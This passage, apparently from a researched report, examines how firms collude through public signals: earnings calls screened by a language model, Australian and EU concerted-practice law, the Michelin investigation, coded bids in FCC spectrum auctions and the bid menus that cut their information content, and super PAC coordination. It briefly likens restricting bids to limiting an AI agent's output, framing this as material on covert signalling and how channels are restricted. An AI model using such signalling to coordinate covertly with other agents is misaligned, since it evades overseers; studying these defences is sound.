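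The same pattern could arise without collusion. If the laws broke up cartels and competition became fiercer, companies might tell investors more because they needed to raise money. In that case, they should also have disclosed more about their contracts with suppliers, which interest investors too but would help a cartel less, and they did not. Companies may instead have wanted to attract customers or persuade antitrust authorities that they had nothing to hide. Bourveau and colleagues leave these explanations open.

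Their measures are also crude. The industry categories are much broader than any cartel, and an executive who says "customer" more often is not necessarily inviting anyone to collude. The contracts are more informative because they can show competitors the actual prices, but the sample contains only 414 yearly observations. The results are good evidence that companies published more when secret collusion became riskier, but weaker evidence that they did so in order to collude.

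There is also some evidence that companies disclose less in public when they can communicate privately. Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu (2026) summarise work by John Kepler on companies that formed strategic alliances, which gave them a chance to exchange information privately. Those companies disclosed less in public about their production decisions and the business conditions they expected.

### Half a million transcripts

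Earnings calls are public, but there are too many for anyone to read them all. For *Collusive Content in Corporate Communications*, Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu (2026) assembled 498,602 transcripts of calls and other investor events held by 18,694 companies between 2002 and 2025. The recordings would take 43 years to play back to back. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, score each transcript from 0 to 100 for signs that the company was trying to coordinate with competitors.

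The model scored 4,360 transcripts (0.9%) at 75 or higher. Because its answers varied between attempts, Azevedo and colleagues had it score each of these ten more times. Only 600 (0.12% of all transcripts) averaged 75 or higher. Harrington then reviewed the 301 with the highest averages and rejected 192 (64%). In most of the rejected transcripts, executives had discussed their own prices or production, or the state of the market, without connecting this to rivals' actions. In 29, he found nothing relevant.

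The 109 transcripts he accepted came from 71 companies, and 88 of them belonged to episodes nobody had documented before. In one, the chief executive of Kirby, an American barge operator, said that the company had done its part to reduce the industry's fleet and that "we need the industry to mirror our actions". The chief executive also estimated how much capacity the industry still had to cut.

We can't estimate how common collusion is from these figures. Harrington was the only auditor, knew that the model had given every transcript a high score, and read only the excerpts it had selected. He was also looking for statements that could help firms coordinate, whether or not they did. Of the 135 transcripts that researchers had already judged collusive, most of them from the airline study, the screen caught only 17 after repeated scoring. It wrongly flagged just 1 of the 254 that researchers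 had judged innocent. Larger and newer models mostly caught fewer of the known cases when given the same instructions and threshold, though Azevedo and colleagues had refined the instructions on the smaller model.

The screen is more useful for deciding where to investigate. It gave high scores to many calls by GOL, a Brazilian airline, between 2012 and 2016, so Azevedo and colleagues read all the earnings calls from those years by GOL and its main competitor, LATAM. The two airlines had repeatedly said that the industry had too many seats, announced their own cuts and criticised smaller airlines for adding flights. Both reduced capacity substantially. Azevedo and colleagues believe this evidence would have justified a prosecution. But they did not estimate how many seats the airlines would have offered without the statements, and LATAM was also telling investors that demand had dropped in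 a weak economy.

In 2025, Tomaso Duso, Harrington and two co-authors published a simpler screen for collusion. According to Azevedo and colleagues, it counts pairs of words such as "competitor should" and "raise price" in companies' public statements. It also considers whether competitors use similar language, whereas the language model judged each transcript separately.

### What investors need to hear

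Executives have a good reason to talk about their industry in public. Investors want to know where prices and production are heading, and securities law encourages companies to tell everyone at once. A rule that deterred executives from speaking publicly would leave shareholders worse informed.

Harrington replies that investors learn nothing from hearing what a company thinks its rivals should do, because everybody already knows that a company would like its competitors to charge more. Such a statement is news to investors only if it makes competitors more likely to raise prices, and then it is valuable to them because it helps firms collude. He would treat such statements as if the company had made them to its rivals in private.

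That argument works well against Valassis, which set out terms for its one competitor. It is less convincing when an executive is explaining a company's prospects. Delta said it couldn't fix the industry alone in answer to an analyst's question about profitability, and shareholders learned from the remark that Delta's own cuts would not be enough. AirTran's chief executive was also answering an analyst. Harrington responds to cases like AirTran's that a statement can inform investors and encourage a rival at the same time, and that its value to investors does not cancel the harm to customers. He is right, but this also means that a regulator cannot identify an invitation to collude just by asking whether the statement was useful to investors.

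The other difficulty is that competitors often do the same thing for the same reason. When fuel becomes more expensive, every airline has a reason to offer fewer seats. A company may also raise its price because it correctly predicts that others will follow, and doing so is usually legal. Harrington suggests looking for rivals who make matching statements and then act as those statements proposed, especially if acting alone would have cost them money. The Atlanta case still failed, even though Delta's own calculations were in evidence.

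Courts have said that firms can reach an illegal agreement through speeches and earnings calls, even though these are public. Harrington writes that the Department of Justice is reluctant to bring a case without evidence of private communications, which leaves most enforcement to private plaintiffs. He proposes that the department publish guidance warning companies against statements about their rivals' future prices or output. Companies could still discuss their own results, and the warning would cover executives' statements about competitors in public and in private. European authorities have opened an investigation into whether tyre makers used earnings calls to collude over prices.

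## What happened when competition law treated private and public messages differently?

In 2011 Australia wrote the distinction between private and public talk into its competition law. The national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), had lost several high-profile price-fixing cases against petrol retailers. The law required a "contract, arrangement or understanding", and the courts had held that even an understanding requires a meeting of minds and some commitment, though a moral commitment is enough. A retailer who told a rival its next price without promising anything was therefore probably not liable.

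In 2007 the ACCC asked for a broader definition of "understanding", but a review of the term led to no change. A 2014 article in The Conversation recounts that the government acted only when people began to worry about competition between banks. The Treasurer, Wayne Swan, cited ACCC advice that banks were signalling their pricing intentions to one another. The resulting law covered only bank deposits and loans, although concerns about petrol stations had first prompted it.

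### Two rules for two channels

The law came into force on 6 June 2012 and contained two prohibitions. *Price signalling*, a page on the legal reference site Australian Competition Law, gives their wording. The first barred a bank from privately disclosing its prices to competitors outside the ordinary course of business, even if the disclosure did no harm. The second covered both private and public disclosures about prices, capacity or strategy, but only if the bank made them for the purpose of substantially lessening competition.

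Suppose a bank wants to raise its mortgage rate, but only if the other banks follow. If an executive phones a rival to say so, the ACCC has to prove little more than that the call took place. If the executive says it in a newspaper interview, the ACCC has to prove the purpose of the statement, and the bank can answer that borrowers deserved some notice.

The Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer Amendment Bill (No.1) 2011 Explanatory Note*, which accompanied a draft of the law, explains why the government drew the line there. Officials found it hard to see why a company would privately give its prices to a competitor, except to keep prices above the competitive level. Public disclosures help customers and inform shareholders, so officials wanted proof of a bad purpose before anyone was punished for making them. They knew that companies could also signal to each other in public.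 A court could infer the purpose from the circumstances, such as how specific the statement was, whether it concerned the future, and whether it was part of a pattern.

The draft treated private disclosure as dangerous in itself, and forbade it even if the same prices were already available to everyone. A bank could not avoid the ban by copying in a non-competitor or sending the message through an intermediary. The Treasury expected the law to remove communication that cartels need to start and continue.

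But companies sometimes have good reasons to discuss prices with a competitor. Banks that lend jointly to one borrower, for example, must agree on what the loan will cost. The draft exempted joint ventures and a few other dealings, and the final law added the broad exception for the ordinary course of business. This weakened the outright ban, because a bank could now defend a private disclosure as routine.

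### A law that nobody used

A panel under the economist Ian Harper soon reviewed the law for the government, along with the rest of competition policy. In *Part 4 — Competition Laws* of its March 2015 final report, the panel noted that the ACCC had not brought any cases under either prohibition. There is no sign that it brought one later. The panel also remarked that "no-one seems happy" with the law. Some of those who made submissions wanted to amend it, some to repeal it, and others, including the ACCC, to extend it to the whole economy.

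The Harper panel agreed that private disclosure is generally more dangerous, because customers cannot see it and so cannot object or go elsewhere before the new price has settled. But the panel worried that the public prohibition might be too broad, since companies announce prices all the time and customers benefit. It also thought the law was too complicated and saw no reason to single out banks.

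These complaints were about the law catching harmless talk, not missing harmful talk. The Australian law therefore provides little evidence about whether a ban on private messages pushes companies into public ones. The evidence that it does comes from the disclosure studies of companies elsewhere. The law may have deterred the banks, the banks may never have talked much in private, or the ACCC may have been unable to prove a purpose. Nobody seems to have measured what the banks did.

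The panel did find a gap in the general law. Companies could coordinate in a way that damaged competition and still escape liability if a court could not find an understanding between them. The panel proposed closing the gap with the European concept of a concerted practice, in which companies knowingly coordinate instead of acting independently, but stop short of an agreement.

Parliament adopted the proposal in 2017 and repealed the law on banks. The new provision forbids a concerted practice that has the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. It applies to every industry and makes no distinction between private and public communication. For both the telephone call and the newspaper interview, the ACCC would now have to ask whether the banks cooperated and whether their cooperation had that purpose, effect or likely effect.

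The change helped companies that talk in private in one respect, because the ACCC now has to show that their conduct affected competition, or was likely or intended to, unless it amounts to a cartel. The effect on invitations that nobody accepts is less clear. The old public prohibition could reach a single bank acting alone. The Harper panel wanted "concerted" to exclude one-sided conduct, but the government's explanation of the new law, quoted in Davidson (2017), *Bills Digest No. 28, 2017-18*, includes conduct that would be likely to establish cooperation. On that reading, a company that invited its rivals to collude, as Valassis did, might still break Australian law even if none of them accepted.

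The ACCC did not secure an enforcement outcome based on concerted practices alone until November 2022 (Jose, Lynch and Latham, 2022, *ACCC lays new turf with first standalone concerted practices enforcement outcome*). It has also accused several egg producers of cartel conduct and concerted practices, according to Australian Competition Law. How an Australian court would treat coordination that took place entirely in public is still largely unclear.

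### Europe's test: does the message reduce uncertainty?

The EU has forbidden concerted practices since its founding treaty. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. The main risk is not knowing what rivals will do. A firm considering a price increase has to guess whether the others will follow. A communication that removes this uncertainty is suspect whether it comes by telephone or in a newspaper.

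Applied literally, this test would prohibit almost any price list. The Court limited it in 1993, in a case about wood pulp producers who announced their prices to customers every quarter. It held that these announcements did not reduce any producer's uncertainty, because a producer making one could not be sure what the others would do. The customers had wanted the information because pulp was a large part of the cost of making paper.

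The result seems sensible, but the reasoning requires too much certainty. A message can be useful to a competitor without making the competitor certain. AirTran's answer to an analyst left Delta with some doubt, but it was enough to change Delta's decision about baggage fees.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had a better case for intervening in container shipping. Shipping lines regularly announced "general rate increases" on their websites and in the press, typically three to five weeks before the starting date. An announcement typically gave the increase per container, the route and the starting date. It was of limited use to customers because it did not give the full price, and the line did not have to follow through on it. The Commission was concerned that a line could announce an increase, see whether others announced something similar, and then confirm, change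 or postpone it at little risk of losing business.

In July 2016 the Commission closed the case by accepting commitments from 14 lines, without finding that they had broken the law. For three years from December 2016, the lines would stop announcing only the size of a price increase. Any price they published had to include the main components of the total, such as fuel and terminal charges. They could not publish a price more than 31 days before it took effect, or charge more than that price while it was valid.

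These rules regulated the content of a public message without closing the channel. They made the announcements more useful to customers, but their effect on signalling is less obvious. A line could still charge less than its published maximum, so it could publish a high figure, wait to see whether its rivals followed, and offer discounts if they did not. The 31-day limit ruled out only the lines' earliest announcements.

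### Michelin and the tyre investigation

The Commission later searched for public signals itself. It obtained hundreds of thousands of earnings call transcripts from a financial data provider, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. It searched them for 100 two-word terms about strategic decisions and 400 about what competitors were doing or would do. Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), notes that the search covered many industries and did not specifically target tyres. Tyre makers stood out because their executives used these terms so often.

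Officials then read the main tyre makers' calls, including ones the search had not flagged. They picked out phrases such as "we want to send a signal", but also "we have a plan to" and "we are able to". In January 2024 inspectors arrived unannounced at the offices of Michelin and several other manufacturers. At Michelin they questioned staff and copied the contents of laptops and phones.

Michelin asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision ordering the inspection. The company argued that such phrases were normal in the industry and that its executives had only been answering analysts' questions. On 9 July 2025, in case T-188/24, the court mostly ruled for the Commission. A bulletin from the Court of Justice of the European Union explains that the Commission needs sufficiently serious grounds for suspicion to order an inspection, but not proof. It can order one even if the statements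 could have an innocent explanation, as long as its own reading is plausible.

The court annulled the decision for the period before 16 January 2019. The Commission had also searched the calls from those years and found nothing relevant, so it could not use later calls to justify its suspicions about that period. According to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case*, the Commission cannot use any seized evidence relating to the earlier period.

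The judgment allows the Commission to inspect a company because of what it said in public, but does not decide whether the statements were illegal. The Commission's suspicions also extend beyond public signalling, since the inspection decision referred to exchanges of sensitive information "including" through public channels. In June 2024 officials also inspected a consultancy that may have helped to arrange the coordination (European Commission, *Commission carries out further unannounced antitrust inspections in tyres sector cartel investigation*, 2024). The court accepted that evidence might otherwise be hidden or destroyed. That risk does not apply to published transcripts, so the inspectors were presumably looking for private messages and for internal documents like T-Mobile's email about KPN.

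The case was still unresolved in late 2026. In May the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) described the Michelin judgment as final, but the Commission does not appear to have brought charges against any tyre maker since.

Privacy can still count against a company under the European test. Also in July 2025, the General Court upheld a finding against Credit Suisse, whose trader had belonged to an invitation-only chat room with currency traders at other banks. The court held that the traders' exchanges had reduced the normal uncertainty in the market. It also gave weight to the advantage they gained over competitors outside the chat room, who could not see the information. A public announcement gives no such advantage, though it can harm customers just as much.

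### Should the law require communication at all?

Australia and the EU no longer consider whether a message was private, but they still require some contact between the companies, so their rules do not cover purely tacit collusion. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether such rules should cover it.

The classic defence of leaving it alone is *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962), by Donald Turner, a law professor and economist who later ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division. In a market with few sellers, each sets its price knowing that the others will respond to a cut. Turner thought that this was simply rational, and that a court could not order a firm to stop. In the earlier example of two petrol stations, such an order would require each station to set its price as if the other would never notice. A court could instead decide the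 right price itself, but it would then become a price regulator.

This argument is strong against punishing silence but weak against punishing announcements, because a company can stop telling analysts what its competitors should do and still take those competitors into account when it sets its prices. The shipping commitments and the orders against Valassis and U-Haul all restricted what companies could say but left them free to watch their rivals.

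Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied to Turner in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969) that having few sellers does not automatically lead to high prices, because each firm has to choose not to undercut the others. He compared this to a contract: one firm makes an offer by raising its price, and its rivals accept by raising theirs. If firms can choose to collude like this, a penalty can deter them, and economists can help courts recognise the collusion from prices, costs and market conditions.

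Posner later took a different view as a judge. In 2015 he ruled for US mobile operators accused of fixing the price of text messages, and wrote that tacit collusion is not illegal. He asked how a firm in such a market could know what price it was allowed to charge. If it had to prove that its price only covered its costs and a reasonable return, antitrust law would turn into something like public utility regulation. This is very close to Turner's objection, which Posner's earlier proposal doesn't really answer.

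Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, argues more directly against the communication requirement. *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) argues that high prices harm customers however the firms arrived at them. Communication also ranges from a signed contract to a raised eyebrow, and economic theory offers no obvious place to draw a line. Kaplow would punish coordinated pricing itself, mainly with fines. A court can fine a firm without telling it how to price, which avoids part of Turner's problem.

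Kaplow also points out that a law against communication can, paradoxically, spare the collusion that is easiest to sustain. Suppose two petrol stations can see each other's signs and keep their prices high without talking, while two others cannot see each other's signs and have to telephone. Customers of both pairs pay the same inflated price. The law punishes only the second pair, although the first pair's collusion may well last longer. Evidence that collusion is easy can even help the defence, because it suggests that the firms had no need to talk.

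The argument is convincing against treating private and public messages differently. Delta would have learned much the same from a telephone call as it did from AirTran's earnings call, and passengers would have paid the same fee. The argument is less convincing against the law requiring a message at all. Delta expected to lose money on the fee until AirTran spoke, so a rule that kept AirTran quiet might have prevented the fee, and AirTran could have obeyed it easily. When firms need to communicate to cause the harm, banning that communication can prevent it with little burden.

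When firms can coordinate prices without talking, which pricing software may make more common, only something like Kaplow's rule can help. But courts would have to tell coordinated prices from prices that are high for other reasons. Even the airline study, with years of data on individual routes, could not rule out that falling demand explained some of the cuts.

### Vague rules and lawful speech

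A rule that treats public and private messages alike needs another way to separate harmful messages from harmless ones, and critics doubt that "concerted practice" does this clearly enough. The consultancy RBB Economics told the Harper panel that the concept could give the regulator "exceptionally wide" discretion to intervene in markets. The panel had first described a concerted practice as a "regular and deliberate activity" by two or more firms. Two competition lawyers, Caron Beaton-Wells and Brent Fisse, objected that this was too narrow, because a single exchange might cause harm, and too broad, because it didn't require the firms to be avoiding competition. The panel replied that "concerted" already had a clear enough meaning, and the 2017 law does not define the term.

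The requirement to show harm to competition, or at least a harmful purpose, protects a company mainly at the end of a case. Michelin's inspection began in January 2024 and finished in March, and the investigation was still open more than two years later. If "we have a plan to" can help justify an inspection, a cautious company may tell its shareholders less. Slaughter and May advises businesses to make sure that the people who speak to investors know which phrases are risky. Nobody seems to have measured how much useful information investors have lost as a result.

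More precise rules would reduce this risk. The shipping lines knew exactly what they could publish and when, and Harrington's proposal to warn companies against making statements about their rivals' future prices or output is nearly as clear. Precise rules are easier to obey, but they are also easier to get around. An executive who has learned which phrases to avoid might stop signalling to competitors, or might keep signalling in different words.

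## How did bidders in US spectrum auctions signal through their bids, and what stopped them?

Besides banning certain phrases, a regulator that runs a market can limit what participants are able to say, much as an operator could limit the form of an AI agent's output. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has run such a market since 1994, when it began auctioning licences to use parts of the US radio spectrum.

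In its early auctions, the FCC offered all the licences at once and took bids in rounds, a format economists call a simultaneous ascending auction. In each round, a company could bid on any licence it was eligible for, as long as it beat the highest bid so far by a set margin. Bidding on all the licences closed together, when a round passed without a new bid. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the name of the company that made it. Because mobile technology was new, the FCC wanted companies to learn what the licences were worth from one another's bids.

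The FCC knew that this openness could help a cartel. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2002), the FCC worried that companies would make a deal elsewhere and use the published bids to check that everyone was keeping to it. It therefore forbade them to discuss or disclose "in any manner the substance of their bids or bidding strategies" during the auction. This wording covered every channel, but the FCC had not foreseen that a company might use the bids themselves to talk to its rivals.

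### The contest for Rochester

Between August 1996 and January 1997 the FCC sold 1,479 licences, one for each of three frequency blocks (D, E and F) in each of 493 numbered local markets. Companies bid in whole dollars, often in the hundreds of thousands or millions, so the last three digits barely affected the price. Some companies used those digits to give a market's number. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), who had earlier advised the Department of Justice on the auction, call this code bidding in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*.

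In the main example, US West and McLeod both wanted the D-block licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. By round 58 McLeod was ahead with a bid of $795,000. In round 59 US West bid $875,000 for Rochester. It also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had led since round 24 with a bid of $287,000. By ending the Waterloo bid in Rochester's market number, US West signalled that it was bidding there because of McLeod's bids for Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, but it also bid $963,000 for Rochester.

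US West then repeated the tactic. In round 64 it bid $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $56,000. McLeod bid $69,000 to recover Marshalltown and gave up on Rochester. US West had been doing the same to McLeod in several other Iowa markets.

The auction gave US West everything that lasting coordination usually needs. US West could tell McLeod what to do, see from the published bids whether McLeod complied, and punish McLeod with the same bid that carried the message.

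Companies also used codes to propose a trade. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) describes how Omnipoint and NextWave competed for Toledo, Ohio, which was market 444. In round 170 Omnipoint bid $513,444 for Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and $67,444 for Salisbury, Maryland, where NextWave was leading. It withdrew both bids immediately, then made slightly lower bids in the next round that also ended in 444. NextWave took back the two licences and stopped bidding for Toledo, although it was willing to pay more. Omnipoint then made no more bids for Lancaster or Salisbury.

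Without Omnipoint's code, NextWave might have misread these bids. As the Department of Justice points out, a company may bid on a licence because it wants it, because it looks cheap, or because the rules take away bidding rights from companies that don't bid enough.

### A fine that did not last

Another company, Mercury, wanted the F-block licence for Lubbock, Texas (market 264). Its rival for that licence, High Plains, was also bidding in Amarillo (market 013). Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock, ending the bid with Amarillo's market number. When High Plains bid again for Lubbock, Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo, this time ending with Lubbock's number. High Plains stopped bidding for Lubbock and complained to the FCC.

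The executive in charge of Mercury's bidding admitted using such bids to threaten rivals. But Mercury argued that the practice was common and legal, and called it "gamesmanship", according to RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. The FCC imposed the fine in 1997 but cancelled it the following year, saying its rule had not given Mercury fair warning. Mercury kept the Lubbock licence. The D.C. Circuit thought the rule probably prohibited coded bids, but it upheld the FCC's decision because nobody had asked the question before the auction.

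Two companies that communicated directly with each other during a 2002 auction fared worse. The FCC fined them $100,000 each and later reduced the fines to $75,000. The same court upheld the fine on one of them, as RCR Wireless News' *Court maintains fine on 2002 auction bidder* reports.

In November 1998 the Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and a third company, 21st Century, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, alleging that they had reached agreements with rivals through their bids. Harrington describes the department as reluctant to sue without evidence of private communications, but here it relied on public ones. The codes made the proposals unusually clear, and the bidding record showed rivals acting on them. The companies settled without paying damages, and the settlements barred their future bids from containing any number, letter or code that identified or linked licences.

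### Did the signals lower prices?

Cramton and Schwartz used a computer to search the auction's 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation. They looked for cases where a company lost the lead on a licence it wanted and soon bid against the same rival somewhere it had shown no recent interest. After checking the results by hand, they accepted 37 bouts of retaliation, some with codes and some without.

Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly. They won 476 of the 1,479 licences, which covered about 40% of the available spectrum by population. They paid $2.50 per person covered on the D and E blocks, while the other bidders paid $4.34. The two groups paid about the same on the F block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stronger.

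Part of the difference on the D and E blocks was due to Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16 per person. The other non-signalling bidders paid $3.58. After adjusting for Sprint's purchases and for differences between markets, such as population growth, income and the number of early bidders, Cramton and Schwartz estimated that signalling bidders paid $3.06 and the others $4.41.

Companies did not clearly pay less than usual for the licences they won by signalling. Cramton and Schwartz predicted the prices of these licences from prices in markets without signalling. The predicted total was only $12 million to $18 million higher than the actual total, in an auction that raised over $2 billion, and a single licence in Seattle accounted for much of the difference.

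They argue that this comparison is misleading, partly because companies signalled where a rival was already driving up the price. The price of Rochester had almost doubled between round 46 and US West's winning bid. A contested licence would normally be expensive, so an ordinary price for one might still be a discount. The threat of retaliation could also have discouraged companies from competing in the first place. That would have lowered prices in markets where nobody signalled, making the comparison prices too low as well.

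This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because even low prices without any signals can count as evidence that the threat worked. The six companies may also have paid less for other reasons. AT&T won 223 of their 476 licences but started only four of the 37 bouts, so signalling may have had little to do with its low prices.

A laboratory experiment provides more direct evidence that bids alone can support collusion. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2001), in *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities*, had people bid repeatedly for two items at a time, with no way to communicate except by bidding. The experimenters assigned the items' values, so they could tell whether a price was low because of collusion or because nobody wanted the item. Pairs of bidders often colluded, especially if they had bid in the same kind of auction before, but groups of five showed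 no sign of it. This fits Cramton and Schwartz's view that attracting more bidders is an effective defence.

### A fixed menu of bids

The FCC responded to the codes mainly by no longer letting companies type in their own bids. In later auctions they had to choose from a menu, often of nine amounts. The lowest was the minimum acceptable bid, and the others were about 10% higher, 20% higher and so on. This also prevented typing errors, which had led several companies to bid ten times what they intended.

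The effect on code bidding can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n such options carries log₂ n bits. Three free digits offer 1,000 combinations and a menu of nine offers nine, so a single bid can carry at most

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits with free digits, and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits with the menu.

Identifying one of 493 markets takes about 8.9 bits of information. A company could do that with the last three digits of a single bid. If it had to choose each bid from a menu of nine amounts, it would need three bids, because two allow only 81 combinations (9 × 9) and three allow 729.

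The menu also made each message much more expensive. If the minimum bid is $1 million, a three-digit ending adds at most $999, or about 0.1%, while each step up the menu adds about $100,000. A company that used all nine choices equally often would bid 40% above the minimum on average. It would pay the extra only if nobody outbid it, but it couldn't count on being outbid.

The menu still lets a company choose which licence to bid on. Choosing one licence out of 1,479 can carry up to 10.5 bits, slightly more than the three free digits. Companies signalled through this choice when they retaliated without a code. In the 1996–97 auction, 7 of the 14 bouts without codes succeeded, as did 12 of the 23 with codes. The numbers are too small, and the selection of cases too subjective, to show which method worked better. AT&T used a code early in the auction and then switched to retaliating without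 one. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that AT&T wanted to avoid attracting the FCC's attention.

Such retaliation continued after the FCC introduced menus. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a case from 2006. T-Mobile led in Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also bid against Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile made no other bid in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

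A company can use a bid like T-Mobile's to tell a rival to stop bidding against it for a licence, if the rival can work out which licence it means. That is easy if the two have just competed for one licence, but much harder if they are competing for several at once. A code would then help to identify the licence.

### Hiding the bidders' names

T-Mobile could retaliate only because it knew which company had outbid it and where that company was leading. For the 2006 auction, the FCC had decided to publish bidders' names if the companies together qualified to bid for at least three times as much spectrum as was on sale, and to hide them if competition was weaker than that. The ratio was 3.04, so the FCC published the names.

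A study by Gregory Rose, as summarised by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, found that established companies then swarmed certain newcomers whenever those newcomers bid on a licence. Most of the established companies lost interest once the newcomer dropped out. If Rose is right, publishing bidders' names helped established companies keep out new competitors as well as coordinate with one another.

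For its 2008 auction of frequencies around 700 MHz, the FCC adopted anonymous bidding. According to its *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007), the FCC would still publish the amount of every bid and the number of companies bidding on each licence. But until bidding closed, it would withhold who had placed each bid, which licences each company had applied for, and the size of each company's deposit. The FCC also warned that a company could break the rule on disclosing strategy by telling the press that it had stopped bidding, and it told applicants not to choose a company name that referred to a licence.

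Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions held under different rules. They counted jump bids, defined as bids more than 5% above the minimum. For the last two auctions, they also counted bouts of apparent retaliation. The table gives the results of their strictest test.

| Auction | Bid amounts | Names published? | Jump bids | Bouts of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Free choice | Yes | 4.3% | Not counted |
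| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Menu of nine | Yes | 1.0% | Not counted |
| Advanced Wireless Services, 2006 | Menu of nine | Yes | 1.1% | 38 |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | Menu of three at most | No | 0.03% | 17 |

Jump bids became much rarer after the FCC introduced menus. In the two auctions with nine options, companies chose the minimum about 99% of the time, so each bid conveyed far less than the 3.2 bits that nine options allow. Apparent retaliation more than halved when the FCC hid bidders' names, even though companies made more than twice as many bids in 2008 as in 2006. But under the loosest test for retaliation, the number of bouts fell only from 317 to 275.

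Bajari and Yeo call this evidence descriptive because much else changed between the auctions. The C block attracted many small companies and had no minimum opening bids, while much larger companies dominated in 2008. Economic theory also offers no clear way to tell collusive bids from innocent ones in auctions this complicated. Companies may have found less obvious ways to collude, or may never have colluded in these auctions.

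The figures have other weaknesses. They leave out the 1996–97 auction, where the best-documented codes appeared. Jump bids nearly vanished in 2008, perhaps partly because the smaller menu of bids left companies little room to make them. Some of the 17 bouts that year were probably coincidences, since companies could not see who had outbid them, and some of the 38 in 2006 may have been too.

Verizon and Google supported anonymity, but MetroPCS, a mobile operator, argued that it would hurt small companies because their lenders are more willing to believe a licence is valuable when they can see which other companies want it. Cramton, writing on behalf of AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. AT&T was one of the six companies that he and Schwartz had identified as regular signallers, but his objection has some merit because the FCC had originally published bids so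 that companies could learn from one another.

Some companies asked the FCC to at least publish the size of each bidder's deposit, so that small bidders could judge the competition. The FCC refused because rivals might use the figures to work out who was bidding and block newcomers. Small bidders could still see how many others wanted a licence and how much they were offering, but not whether a bid came from an experienced operator or a speculator.

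The FCC has since restricted bids further. In its rules for a June 2026 sale, *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025), the FCC raises the price of each licence from round to round while more than one company wants it, and companies mainly decide whether to stay in at the new price. The FCC's usual limits on information and its ban on discussing bids also applied, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). A company can still keep bidding on a licence just to make a rival pay more, but the rival cannot easily tell who is doing it or why.

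## How do US campaigns direct super PACs through public websites?

The FCC could limit what bidders said to one another because it ran the auction and decided which bids they could make. The Federal Election Commission has no such power over campaigns. Candidates can publish almost anything on their own websites, so the FEC can only decide which messages make a super PAC's spending count as a contribution.

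The idea that spending can be a contribution goes back to *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. As Jonathan Bailey (2026) recounts in *Redboxing, Reverse Redboxing, and Buckley*, Congress had limited what people could give to a candidate and what they could spend on their own political messages. The Court upheld the limits on giving, because a donation expresses support for a candidate and a bigger donation expresses little more. It struck down most of the limits on spending, because that money pays for speech. To stop donors from evading the limits on giving, the Court let the government treat spending that a donor arranges with a candidate as a disguised contribution. It worried less about independent spending, since an ad planned without the candidate may not help much, and the candidate has less reason to return the favour.

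In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Court accepted that coordination doesn't require an agreement, since money spent after a "wink or nod" can be as useful to a candidate as cash. Coordination mattered more after *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Court held that independent spending does not corrupt candidates, even if a corporation pays for it. A donor can now give a candidate up to $3,500 per election and a super PAC any amount. Super PACs spent about $62 million on the 2010 elections and more than $2 billion on the 2020 elections, according to Kaveri Sharma's *Voters Need to Know* (2021).

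### A request that anyone can read

The statute's phrase "request or suggestion" makes no exception for public requests, but the FEC created one when it explained its coordination rules in 2003. It wrote that the phrase covered requests "made to a select audience" but not requests to the general public. The phrase therefore covers a request that a campaign emails to a particular group, but not the same request posted on a web page that anyone can open. The FEC made the same distinction between a speech at an invitation-only dinner and an advertisement in a newspaper.

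Exempting public messages from the coordination rules made some sense in 2003, before super PACs existed. Candidates constantly ask the public for help, and a supporter who responds by buying an ad should not have to fear breaking the law. The test is also easy to apply. But because it depends on who can read a message, it also exempts messages that a campaign posts for the very few visitors to its website who can buy half a million dollars of television time.

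The FEC confirmed its reading in a case about a tweet. In February 2020 Michael Halle, a senior official in Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign, tweeted that Buttigieg's military record and final Iowa message would work in any state, and that Nevadans in particular needed to see them "on the air through the caucus". VoteVets, a progressive veterans' group, then spent $639,000 on television ads in Nevada praising Buttigieg's military service.

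In *CLC Files Complaint Alleging Illegal Coordination Between Buttigieg Campaign and Super PAC*, the Campaign Legal Center points out that the FEC's safe harbour for public information does not cover requests and suggestions. In the complaint, it also argued that VoteVets was the only outside group spending significant sums on Buttigieg, so nobody else could have been expected to respond.

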